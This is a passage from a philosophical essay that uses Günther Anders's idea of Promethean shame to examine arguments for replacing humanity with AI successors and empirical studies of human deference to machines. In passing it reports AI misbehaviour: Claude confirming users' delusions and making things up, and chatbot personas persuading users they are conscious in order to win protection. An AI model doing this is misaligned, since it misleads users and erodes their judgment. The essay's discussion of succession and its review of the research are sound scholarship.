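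Faggella's condition makes his view much more defensible than Sutton's but harder to apply. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and a company that wanted its product to look worthy could train it to talk as if it were conscious. Handing the future to a successor is also probably irreversible, because people who chose the wrong one would have no power left to correct the mistake.

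### Shiller's argument for replacement

The most careful case for welcoming machine successors is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017), whose argument has five premises.

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness and the ability to love or feel joy.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our defects. Evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, so we age, want things we cannot have, and are often cruel.
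3. Artificial creatures could therefore live much better lives than we do. They could also live on fewer resources, since they would not need farmland.
4. If we can make later generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we ought to do it, even when our choice changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
5. Replacement could cost existing people little. Each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final one would have artificial companions.

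Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide, and he accepts that people may have a right to natural children, whatever he thinks of that choice. He argues that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do, but he declines to call it an obligation.

Shiller defends the fourth premise, the main moral claim in the argument, by comparison with pollution. Suppose a dirty energy policy leads to a future population with a well-being of 50 on some scale, and a clean policy leads to a population of different people with a well-being of 80. The people in the dirty world can't complain that the policy harmed them, because they would not have existed without it. If the dirty policy is still wrong, it must be because 50 is worse than 80. A human future at 50 and an artificial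 future at 80 differ in the same way, so we have the same kind of reason to choose the artificial one. Shiller adds that if harms to the future counted and benefits did not, almost every large policy would be forbidden, because almost all of them do some harm.

This is a good argument, and people who want humanity to continue can't dismiss it by pointing out that extinction sounds horrible. But they can question whether the comparison holds. In the pollution case, we choose between two futures for humanity, and we may care about those future people partly because they continue something we belong to. Shiller would call this a bias in favour of our own species, like a bias in favour of one's own race.

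The fifth premise looks weaker. Shiller considers whether the last people would be lonely, but not whether everyone before them would lose something. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine humanity becoming infertile and dying out peacefully. He argued that many activities, such as cancer research or building up an institution, would lose much of their point for people now alive. If so, the loss is not small. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher agrees that our lives gain meaning from human-like lives that continue after us, but thinks artificial offspring could provide that continuation. Whether they could depends on whether people would care about them in the same way, which is an empirical question.

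Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives life depth. He replies that designers could include the best amount of imperfection, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already found it. The second is that it would be better to improve human beings. He thinks starting again would be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. The third is that diversity matters. He replies that designers could produce more of it than nature has, and that small communities of human beings could remain for variety's sake, so the mildest form of his proposal does not require human extinction.

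Shiller also observes that readers may treat the argument as a *reductio* and reject a premise because they find the conclusion unacceptable. The first premise is the easiest to reject, since we may never know whether an artificial mind is conscious. He calls this response reasonable but precarious, because better knowledge of minds could one day remove the doubt.

### The wish to be replaced

Anders would first have asked why the people making these arguments want to disappear. In the essay on Promethean shame, he says that people who compare themselves with machines come to see the human being as a "defective design". According to a Hannah Arendt Center essay on Anders and transhumanism, he thought that "the moral imperative is now transferred from the human being to the gadget". In his view, people who once asked what a person ought to become now ask what the device could become, and they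 treat their own bodies as holding it back. The same essay quotes a short hymn by Anders in which people fit together like metal bars, "prosthesis to prosthesis", and no longer know shame.

Anders calls the attitude of the "human engineer", the person who wants to refit people for machines, "arrogant self-degradation". The engineer degrades himself by treating his body as raw material of poor quality. He is arrogant because he thinks everything, himself included, should be designed. Anders defines Promethean pride as wanting to owe everything, even oneself, to oneself alone. Someone with that ambition will find his own birth embarrassing, because he could not have arranged it.

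Bellafiore applies this to the singularity, when some futurists expect AI to improve explosively and people to merge with it. On his reading, people feel smaller as they build greater machines, until they merge with the machines and the source of their shame disappears. "Humanity must debase itself totally in order to escape its debasement," he writes. He adds that Anders thought shame concerned what we cannot change, whereas life extension and embryo screening now promise to make our limits optional.

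This reading fits people who want to merge with machines. According to one guest's paraphrase in Laura Spinney's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026), the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, how amazing it was to be the last generation that had to think about "procreating biologically". The remark is a very good example for Anders's argument.

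But Bellafiore's reading fits successionism less well. In Shiller's proposal, no one merges with anything. The last humans die as humans, and any shame they feel ends with them. To rescue the reading, we might say that successionists identify with the machines as a parent identifies with a successful child. Sutton's pride in our "offspring" could be read this way, and so could his preference for designed minds over replicated ones, which is close to the preference for having been made that Anders describes. Yet Sutton expresses no shame. If pride and humility both count as evidence of Promethean shame, it is hard to say what a successionist without it would sound like.

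One way to test Anders's diagnosis is to ask whether each writer would welcome a successor that was happier than us but less impressive. Someone who was ashamed before superior machines would not want to give way to it. Faggella would presumably refuse, since he has written of wanting a successor that is "above man as man is above rodents". Shiller's principle would favour it, provided that its life really was better. He even says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should replace all wild animals, because their lives contain so much suffering. Shame before machines doesn't explain a case for replacing animals. Shiller is worried about suffering, so Anders's diagnosis does not apply to him.

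Welfare is also the most important reason to welcome machine successors. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Andrés Vaccari (2019) criticises the claim that posthumans would be better off, but he regards greater welfare as the only morally compelling reason for wanting to become posthuman. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes how a being might deserve more consideration than a person because it is capable of much more happiness. Someone can accept this and still be content to have been born rather than made.

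### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, offers a rival explanation. He asks why successionism might spread, leaving aside whether it is true, though he thinks it false and dangerous. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. The thought of becoming obsolete saddens them, yet they have learned to associate technology with progress. These beliefs and feelings conflict, and an ideology that relieves the discomfort will tend to spread. Successionism relieves it very well, because it lets people who endanger humanity see themselves as heroes of a cosmic story.

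Kulveit thinks the materials already exist, including contempt for human beings as "dumb apes", the comparison of human loyalty with racism, the image of AIs as children, and claims about the direction of history. He adds that chatbots may also spread milder versions of these ideas, since a persona that persuades users it is conscious may gain their protection.

Kulveit's account resembles Anders's, but Anders describes shame about what one is, whereas Kulveit mostly describes guilt about what one is doing. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be most common among people close to the development of advanced AI, and he expects it to grow as that AI gets nearer. If Anders is right, it should also appeal to people who have never built anything but feel outclassed. Moravec and Sutton fit Kulveit's account, since both worked on the machines they welcome, but two examples prove little, and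 I know of no survey that has compared the two groups.

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that Kulveit's essay could discredit almost any belief. One pointed out that people may also believe in AI catastrophe because they enjoy having a secret, high-stakes insight, and that this does not show they are wrong. Kulveit replied that ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly anything. People therefore probably choose the reasons that suit what they already believe. He also said that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he meant.

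His reply has some force against a slogan on social media, but much less against Shiller, a philosopher who set out his premises in a journal and noted where a reader could reject the argument. Opponents of successionism may also be biased, because evolution would have made us attached to our own species whether or not it was worth keeping. Shiller makes this point when he asks readers to set such biases aside. If shame is a reason to suspect successionism, then this attachment is a reason to suspect its rejection too, and we still have to argue about the premises.

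Kulveit argues briefly against handing the future to machines in an appendix. He says that humanity could still become much wiser, so a decision to hand over should wait for wiser people. He also says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would mainly have to come about by force or trickery. Finally, he accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some handover might one day be good, then behaving as if the handover we are likely to get would be good. I think the last criticism is the most useful, because someone can accept every one of Shiller's premises and still oppose every AI company now in business.

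### A creature without a fixed nature

Anders can't argue that replacing human beings would violate their nature, as many people who want to keep humanity would. In lectures and essays from around 1930, long before his book on obsolescence, he argued that human beings are distinguished by having no fixed nature. Hunter Bolin calls this Anders's negative anthropology in *Unworldliness* (2024). A migratory bird is born knowing its route and finds what it needs already in the world, whereas a human being has weak instincts, has to learn everything from experience, and builds an artificial world because the natural one does not suit. Anders concluded that artificiality is our nature, so there was never an original human state for technology to spoil.

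He also told this as a myth. In early drafts of his novel about Molussia, as the Political Theology Network recounts, the gods are bakers who have finished creation and are bored with it. They add one more creature, the human being, which they knead but do not bake. It has no purpose, and the world was complete without it. Anders wrote these drafts decades before he described human beings as superfluous in the factory.

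A successionist could find much support in this. If humans have always remade themselves, making artificial minds continues an old habit. If the world never needed us, we have no special claim to it, which is close to Sutton's warning against feeling entitled because "we are here first". Anders would also have to agree with Shiller that being natural is not a virtue in itself.

Anders might answer that a designed successor would lack the openness he found in human beings. An engineer builds a device for a purpose, so the successor would be more like the bird than the half-baked human. This is a good objection to Sutton's picture of minds that we understand because we designed them. It is weaker against today's machines, whose abilities come from training and often surprise the people who trained them. Sutton also wants future AI to learn continually from its own experience. Anders took learning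 from experience as a sign that a creature had no ready-made place in the world, so an AI of that kind might be as unfinished as we are.

So his anthropology is neutral. It removes one bad argument for keeping humanity, but it gives no reason to replace humanity either, because beings without a purpose can't have failed to fulfill it. Anders can still object when someone judges people by the standard of machine performance, because he never accepted that standard. This objection applies to Moravec's evolutionary race and Faggella's ranking of men and rodents, but not to Shiller, who judges a life by how well it goes for the creature living it.

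### Spirit and intelligence

Rüdiger Safranski, a German philosopher and biographer, has a more reassuring answer in *Die vierte Kränkung* ("The Fourth Blow"), which a columnist discusses in Mint (2026). The title refers to Sigmund Freud, who wrote in 1917 that science had humiliated humanity three times. Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that we descend from animals, and Freud himself found that we are not masters of our own minds. Safranski's fourth humiliation is that machines will surpass our intelligence. He replies that *Geist*, or spirit, has always made us special, rather than intelligence. By *Geist* he means an inner life that hopes, fears and suffers. In his view, AI has only "dead spirit", and the danger is that we will mistake its imitation of us for a real inner life.

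If Safranski is right that AI can never become conscious, he has answered Shiller, Rees and Faggella, because none of them wants a world with nobody to enjoy it. But the columnist objects that Safranski simply assumes this, when we barely understand what consciousness is. If Safranski is wrong, his answer helps those who welcome machine successors, because someone who rests human worth on inner life has little to say when a machine with a richer inner life appears.

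Safranski's answer also would not cure the shame that Anders described, because the dying man in the Californian hospital already had an inner life and still asked for a spare.

### The friend of humankind

Anders defends humanity when he discusses nihilism in connection with the bomb. He describes a circular mood in which people tell themselves that the bomb is acceptable because there is no point to us anyway, and that we are good for nothing anyway now that the bomb is here. With "AI" in place of "bomb", this is close to some of the remarks Kulveit collected. Anders replies that the final word "does not belong to the metaphysician, but solely to the friend of humankind", and he offers no proof that there is a point to us.

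The reviewer in Public Discourse thinks this kind of appeal fails. In his view, Anders asks people to enlarge their moral feelings but cannot say what the enlarged feelings should contain, so the appeal amounts to an act of will. The reviewer thinks Anders needs a doctrine of human nature by which we could judge which technologies respect it, and finds one in Christianity. A believer can use that reply, but it won't persuade Shiller, who would ask why God's purposes should exclude happier creatures.

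I think the friend of humankind has a better case than the reviewer allows. People do not usually need a theory of their friends' value before they refuse to exchange them. If a man learned that someone wittier and kinder could take his friend's place, he would not see this as a reason to swap, and we would think less of him if he did. G. A. Cohen defended a general version of this attitude in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), arguing that we have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even if we could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. On this view, Shiller's arithmetic is correct but omits our reason to keep existing humanity.

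Cohen did not think this reason always outweighs others, and Shiller is offering lives that are *significantly* better, perhaps for millions of years. Bernard Williams went further in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after fair consideration, that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought the only question left for a human being would then be which side he was on. He also denied that loyalty to humanity resembles racism. Racists usually feel they must invent some further defect in the people they despise, whereas people openly give "he's a human being" as a reason for helping a stranger.

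None of this would persuade someone who feels no such loyalty, and Anders does not seem to have thought that anything could. His answer also has a gap that he had no reason to notice in the 1950s. The bomb would have killed people who wanted to live, so a friend of humankind had an obvious reason to oppose it. Shiller's gradual replacement would kill no one, so the friend must care about the continuation of humanity, as well as the people in it, to oppose it. Anders plainly cared about both, but he gives no argument that someone who cares about people should also care whether humanity continues.

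The gap matters less in practice than in philosophy, because Shiller's version depends on people freely choosing to have fewer children, generation after generation. He doesn't outright condemn anyone who declines to do so. A company that builds a successor without waiting for that choice can't appeal to his argument, and it has an even weaker answer to Anders, who thought that whatever can affect everyone is everyone's business.

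## Do people react to superior machines as Anders said they would?

Anders's claim that people are ashamed of being human is a psychological one. He supported it with a few scenes, including a silent man at an exhibition, a dying man who asked about spares, and a pachinko player with an artificial leg. These scenes can't show how common such reactions are, but they suggest predictions that can be tested. If he was right, people should feel lessened by a machine that does something better than they can, defer to it even when it is wrong, lose the skills it takes over, and stop feeling responsible for what they do with its help.

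One of these claims can be true without the others. A doctor might rely on a machine without feeling inferior to it, and a Go player might feel crushed by one and still play better than ever. Loss of skill is the least closely related to what Anders wrote. He complained that automation turns a worker into a watchman, and forgetting how to do the work would be a likely result.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

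Machines have been superior longest in board games, so these are the best place to start. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov suspected IBM of cheating and went on playing until 2005, when he retired as the top-rated player in the world. He did not conclude that nobody had cheated until *Deep Thinking* (2017). He was angry for a long time, but he did not act ashamed before the machine, as Anders said people would.

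In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Programs have since become so much stronger than people that games without a handicap are no longer worth playing. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, the strongest current program, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%, then won the other two. He said beforehand that beating AI without a handicap was "currently impossible".

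Go programs that play better than people have also become easy to make. In March 2026 Lee described the kind of program he wanted to a set of AI agents, and they built it in about twenty minutes around a freely available engine. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* reported that he thought it was stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced.

Lee is the best-known person to have reacted roughly as Anders predicted. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career. He told the Yonhap news agency that even as number one he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He told The New York Times that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing" (*Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, The Star, 2024).

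He also had another reason for leaving. Gizmodo reported that he was in a dispute with the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea, over its use of membership fees.

Lee Sedol reacted differently to being outclassed by a person. When he turned professional at 13, the leading player was Lee Chang-ho, whom he calls "truly the AlphaGo of that time" in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. He wept after losing a final to Lee Chang-ho in 2001, and beat him two years later. He doubts that he ever fully surpassed him, but Lee Chang-ho gave him something to aim at. AlphaGo's successors did not, because no amount of work would have closed the gap. Lee Sedol's case therefore supports the claim that a machine can take away the purpose of an expert's work. It does not show Promethean shame in the strict sense, since he was mourning the loss of his place at the top and said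 nothing about having been born instead of made.

Lee Sedol's mood also changed. In 2016 he insisted that he had lost and humanity had not. In 2026, after losing to the program he had ordered, he smiled and called AI a partner, according to ZDNet Korea's column *AI에게 지고 웃은 이세돌, '먼저 온 미래'를 껴안다*. An AI company had organised the event, which may have encouraged him to be cheerful, but he may also have come to terms with his 2016 defeat in the ten years since.

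### Go players since AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, found that the quality of professional Go play was nearly flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016. If superior machines simply demoralised experts, it should have fallen. The study covered 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. The researchers had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations for each move, then scored the move by comparing its chance of winning with that of the move KataGo preferred.

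They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before superhuman programs, these new moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on their quality index. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so the difference shrank to only about 0.09. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game than before.

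The players seem to have done more than memorise the machine's answers. When Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by then nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before, so memorised answers would not have helped.

*Computers and chess masters*, a study of AI and elite players, describes a natural experiment that makes it less likely that the rise after 2016 had some other cause, such as better training methods. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The study also reports that Choi and colleagues found younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

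*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) treats each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas. It uses the Go program KataGo to estimate how strongly a change in one part of the board affects the others, and summarizes this as a single number called tension. When tension is high, one move can unsettle several areas at once. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension stayed level until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Professionals now tolerate more tension than their predecessors did, but their errors still increase in the late middle game, while the programs' errors stay low.

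The title of that study claims too much. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so superhuman AI cannot have started it, though it may have sped it up.

The reaction also has a less cheerful side, which Anders would have called human engineering. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train every day with programs like KataGo and replicate their suggestions instead of developing their own style. It says that over 37% of Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's choice. A match rate of this size doesn't prove copying, because Shin and colleagues found a rate of 40% among professionals in general, over a period that mostly predates such programs. The two counts probably cover different parts of the game, however.

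*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. Beheim found that AI disrupted openings only modestly and briefly. The variety of openings has declined recently, but over the same period many small circles of players merged into a few large ones, which could explain the decline without AI.

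Lee complains instead that learning Go from AI is like looking at the answer sheet, according to The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*. Someone who studies the answers may well get better marks but still feel that the discoveries are no longer his own. Anders's claim that industry had defrauded workers of making things is the part of his account that fits Go best. Lee also told an audience in July 2026 that AI has widened the gap between the best players and everyone else because the best players use it best, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026).

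Go therefore contradicts the claim that people lose skill when a machine surpasses them. But Go is unusual because players study with the program and then have to compete without it, against opponents who will punish their mistakes.

### Doctors and the polyp detector

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. AI software now analyzes the video during the procedure and draws a box around anything suspicious. Usually nobody tells the doctor what she missed.

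The evidence of skill loss that attracted the most attention comes from a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only this study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four centres and at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some from the three months before the AI software arrived and the rest from the three months after. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, the kind of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused the drop, about six in every hundred patients left with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

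The study covered only six months in one country and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so different patients or the season might account for some of the fall. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect might be small.

A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), tested whether any such loss lasts. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

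| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They also seemed to do better after it was taken away than they had at the start, but this gain almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each examination, because the three who did the fewest examinations in the last phase had also found the fewest polyps at the start. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse between the first phase and the last, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

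The two studies can both be right, because Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors who were still using AI in other examinations that same week, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors after the AI had been removed. Doctors' skill may decline while they use AI and recover after they stop. If so, a hospital that keeps the software permanently has little reason to be reassured, because its doctors never reach the third phase, without AI.

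The study by Pedersen and colleagues also has weaknesses. Doctors estimated the size of polyps by eye, and some beginners did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14. The beginners were also gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who trained with AI did better later without it, but the study compared only six people.

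Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes over a shorter distance when the software was on. The doctors seem to have begun waiting for the software to draw its box, which sounds very much like Anders's watchman. Current evidence gives some support to the claim about skill for people who work with a machine beside them, but it hasn't been proven that the loss of skill lasts.

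### When the machine is wrong

Deferring to a better judge is sensible, so following AI advice does not show that anything has gone wrong. A useful experiment has to include cases where the advice is bad.

For "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. No patient's diagnosis depended on these assessments, and radiologists might take more care in a clinic. Still, accuracy dropped sharply among people whose job is to examine the images themselves.

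The Norwegian doctors show that people also resist such machines. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use the software, and some doctors found its warning sound especially disturbing. Anders did not allow for the possibility that people would find a superior machine annoying.

So Anders's claim about deference has good support, but he left out that expertise partly protects people. That makes the colonoscopy results more worrying, since a doctor whose own detection skills have declined is less able to catch a machine's wrong answer.

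### What people let Claude decide

We can't learn from experiments on doctors how people behave at home, where nobody has trained them and the question may be whether to leave a husband. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

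They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". They also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user coming back to express regret.

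The most common severe cases, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in about one in 2,100, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. The potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

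Some of the severe cases resemble Anders's satires. Users addressed Claude as "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions, and told it that it knew better than they did. One group of heavily dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first. But in the second most common type of conversation flagged for treating Claude as an authority, users made Claude call *them* master. The software flagged these by mistake, so nobody knows how common they are, but they fit badly with the idea that people feel inferior to machines.

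User ratings are more favourable to Anders. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but users who had come to believe something false rated the conversation highly, presumably because they did not know it was false. These users at least did not complain, which fits Anders's claim that the ideal subject of surveillance helps willingly.

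These findings call for caution because Sharma and colleagues studied only one company's product and saw single conversations, not what people did afterwards. Actual harm is therefore probably more common than they could detect. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, they found that troubling conversations became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people who give ratings may have changed over that year.

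The definition of disempowerment leaves out cases that matter more for Anders. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deference nor loss of skill is disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation. A programmer who lets Claude write everything and forgets how to program would not count as disempowered, provided the programs do what he wants. Anders would have placed him among the most disempowered. The study therefore shows that people seldom surrender their judgement completely, but it can't show how many have quietly stopped using it.

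### Feeling responsible

Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them, often to lovers or relatives, and later came back to say "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". Anders would have recognised the second remark, which blames the machine. But these users also regretted what they had sent, which implies that they still thought the act was partly their own.

A better test is whether people behave worse when they act through a machine. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in "Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour" (2025). Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number, which gave them a reason to lie. When they reported the number themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them and chose only its goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit. Between 12% and 16% of this group chose complete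 honesty.

Nobody in the second group had to lie or ask the machine to lie. They moved a setting towards profit and left the machine to interpret it. This is very close to the arrangement Anders described, in which each person does something harmless and the machine produces the result. The stakes were small, though, and a vague instruction to a human assistant might have a similar effect. The experiment measured only what people did, so it supports the claim about conduct but leaves open whether they felt guilty.

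It also has little to do with superiority. A machine reports dice rolls no better than a person does, and the people in Anders's main examples, the bomber crew and Eichmann's officials, could not shift responsibility onto a cleverer machine.

### Shame and self-worth

Commentators often say that people feel ashamed before AI. An essay from SSE Riga, a business school in Latvia, applies Promethean shame directly to programs such as ChatGPT and says that we measure ourselves against our creations and find ourselves lacking, but it offers no data. The ZDNet Korea columnist does report his own experience. When AI produces a phrase he would not have thought of, he feels slightly defeated and amazed at once, which is close to the mixture Anders described in the man watching a computer.

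Experiments offer less support for Anders's view. In "Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement" (2019), Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni asked people to imagine workers losing their jobs. Most preferred that other people's jobs go to humans rather than robots, but the preference reversed when they imagined losing their own. They expected a robot to threaten their self-worth less than a human replacement would, though they thought it would be worse for their economic future.

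Anders would lead us to expect almost the opposite. A person who loses to a colleague has to ask what the colleague has that he lacks, but hardly anyone compares himself with a robot in that way. The participants only imagined the situation, and did so before chatbots could write a decent letter, so the result may not hold for a translator or an illustrator today. Lee's experience suggests the reverse, since the human champion spurred him on and the program ended his career. But Lee could not avoid the comparison, because winning was his job.

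Some office workers also feel shame about AI, but for using it. In "Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI" (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll report four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. People expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and observers did judge AI users that way. This suggests that human effort still carries prestige, whereas on Anders's account workers should be embarrassed by what they make without help.

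So people may feel lessened by better machines in some cases, mostly where their standing depends on being the best, but the evidence is against this being a general reaction. None of these studies tested anything like the deepest form of the claim, that people are ashamed of having been born.

### What would count against Anders

A defender of Anders can always answer that ashamed people hide their shame, since Anders treats hiding as the evidence of shame in the exhibition scene. Lee's career therefore can't test the theory, because every stage of it can be made to fit. A claim that humanity has not lost can be read as denial, retirement as shame, and laughter as siding with the machine.

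Researchers can test for hidden shame by predicting in advance what it would make people do, rather than relying on what people admit. Suppose they have people lose a contest by the same margin, and tell half of them that the opponent was a person and half that it was a machine. Afterwards, everyone can practise unobserved or show their work to a stranger. If Anders is right, those told they lost to a machine should avoid both more often than the others. If they avoid them less often, and this holds across different tasks and among people who care about the skill, the claim about inferiority is wrong, even if participants hide their feelings.

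The contest would not be enough to test Anders's stranger claim, that people wish they had been made rather than born, since anyone may dislike losing. Researchers could instead offer people a change that makes them more like a device without improving their performance, such as a body part that is easier to replace but works no better than the old one. Someone who only wants to win would have no use for it, but someone who feels the shame Anders describes should want it. If hardly anyone does, even in trades where machines have taken over, that would count strongly against the claim.

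Pocket calculators have beaten nearly everyone at arithmetic for half a century without causing any visible shame. Anders might reply that people protected themselves by deciding that arithmetic had never mattered much. Researchers could test that reply by asking people which abilities matter most to being human, then asking the same people again after machines have overtaken them at some of these. If people then rate those abilities as less important, the machines have hurt their pride, even if they deny it. If they value the abilities as highly as before and think no less of themselves, Anders was wrong about them.

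## Does Anders's stress on human inadequacy show something that alignment research misses?

Alignment researchers mostly ask how to give a machine the right aims. Anders asked what is wrong with the people who make machines, and concluded that they cannot imagine, feel or take responsibility for most of what they do. Both questions matter when companies train chatbots. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until the second model rates its answers highly. If the people choose badly, the chatbot learns from their bad choices.

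Some alignment researchers noticed this early. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued in "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) that people know too little and are too biased for developers to rely on whatever answers they give. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and Askell proposed studying debate first without AI, with human experts arguing before a judge who knows less than they do. If a skilled human liar can fool the judge, a superhuman AI presumably can too. Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, and whether training makes people better at judging.

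Alignment researchers don't assume that people are adequate. But Irving and Askell treat human weakness as fairly stable, something psychologists can measure and engineers can work around. Anders thought that living with machines changes people, including their idea of a good decision.

### People who already fit the machine

Anders called the refitting of people to machines "human engineering," an American term that usually meant fitting machines to people. During the Second World War, pilots of the B-17 bomber sometimes pulled up the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls looked alike and sat close together, and he solved the problem by giving them different shapes. People in his field called such work human engineering. But the armed forces also selected and drilled people to suit their equipment, and Political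 Theology's essay on the soul argues that military training perfected human engineering in Anders's sense and that social media now does the same to everyone.

A worry for alignment is that people may no longer notice they are being refitted to suit their products. *Torturing things until they confess* (Schraube, 2005) explains Anders's idea that products have a "thirst" which their owners take on. A car needs petrol, spare parts, streets and refineries, so its owner comes to want them too. If engineers trained a town-planning system on the preferences of people who had driven all their lives, it might learn those preferences perfectly and recommend more car parks. The system would be aligned with the drivers, but some of the preferences it learned would have come from their cars.

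The cryptographer Wei Dai described a version of this for AI in "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" (2018). Trained systems can behave strangely in situations unlike their training, and Dai argued that human values probably have the same weakness. Even an AI that sincerely wants to help could therefore damage them. It might give people so much power so fast that "their moral development can't keep up", or persuade them with moral arguments that are wrong but very convincing. Dai called such weaknesses human safety problems and thought AI designers had an obligation to address them. His point about moral development is almost the same as Anders's Promethean gap, though nothing suggests that he took it from Anders.

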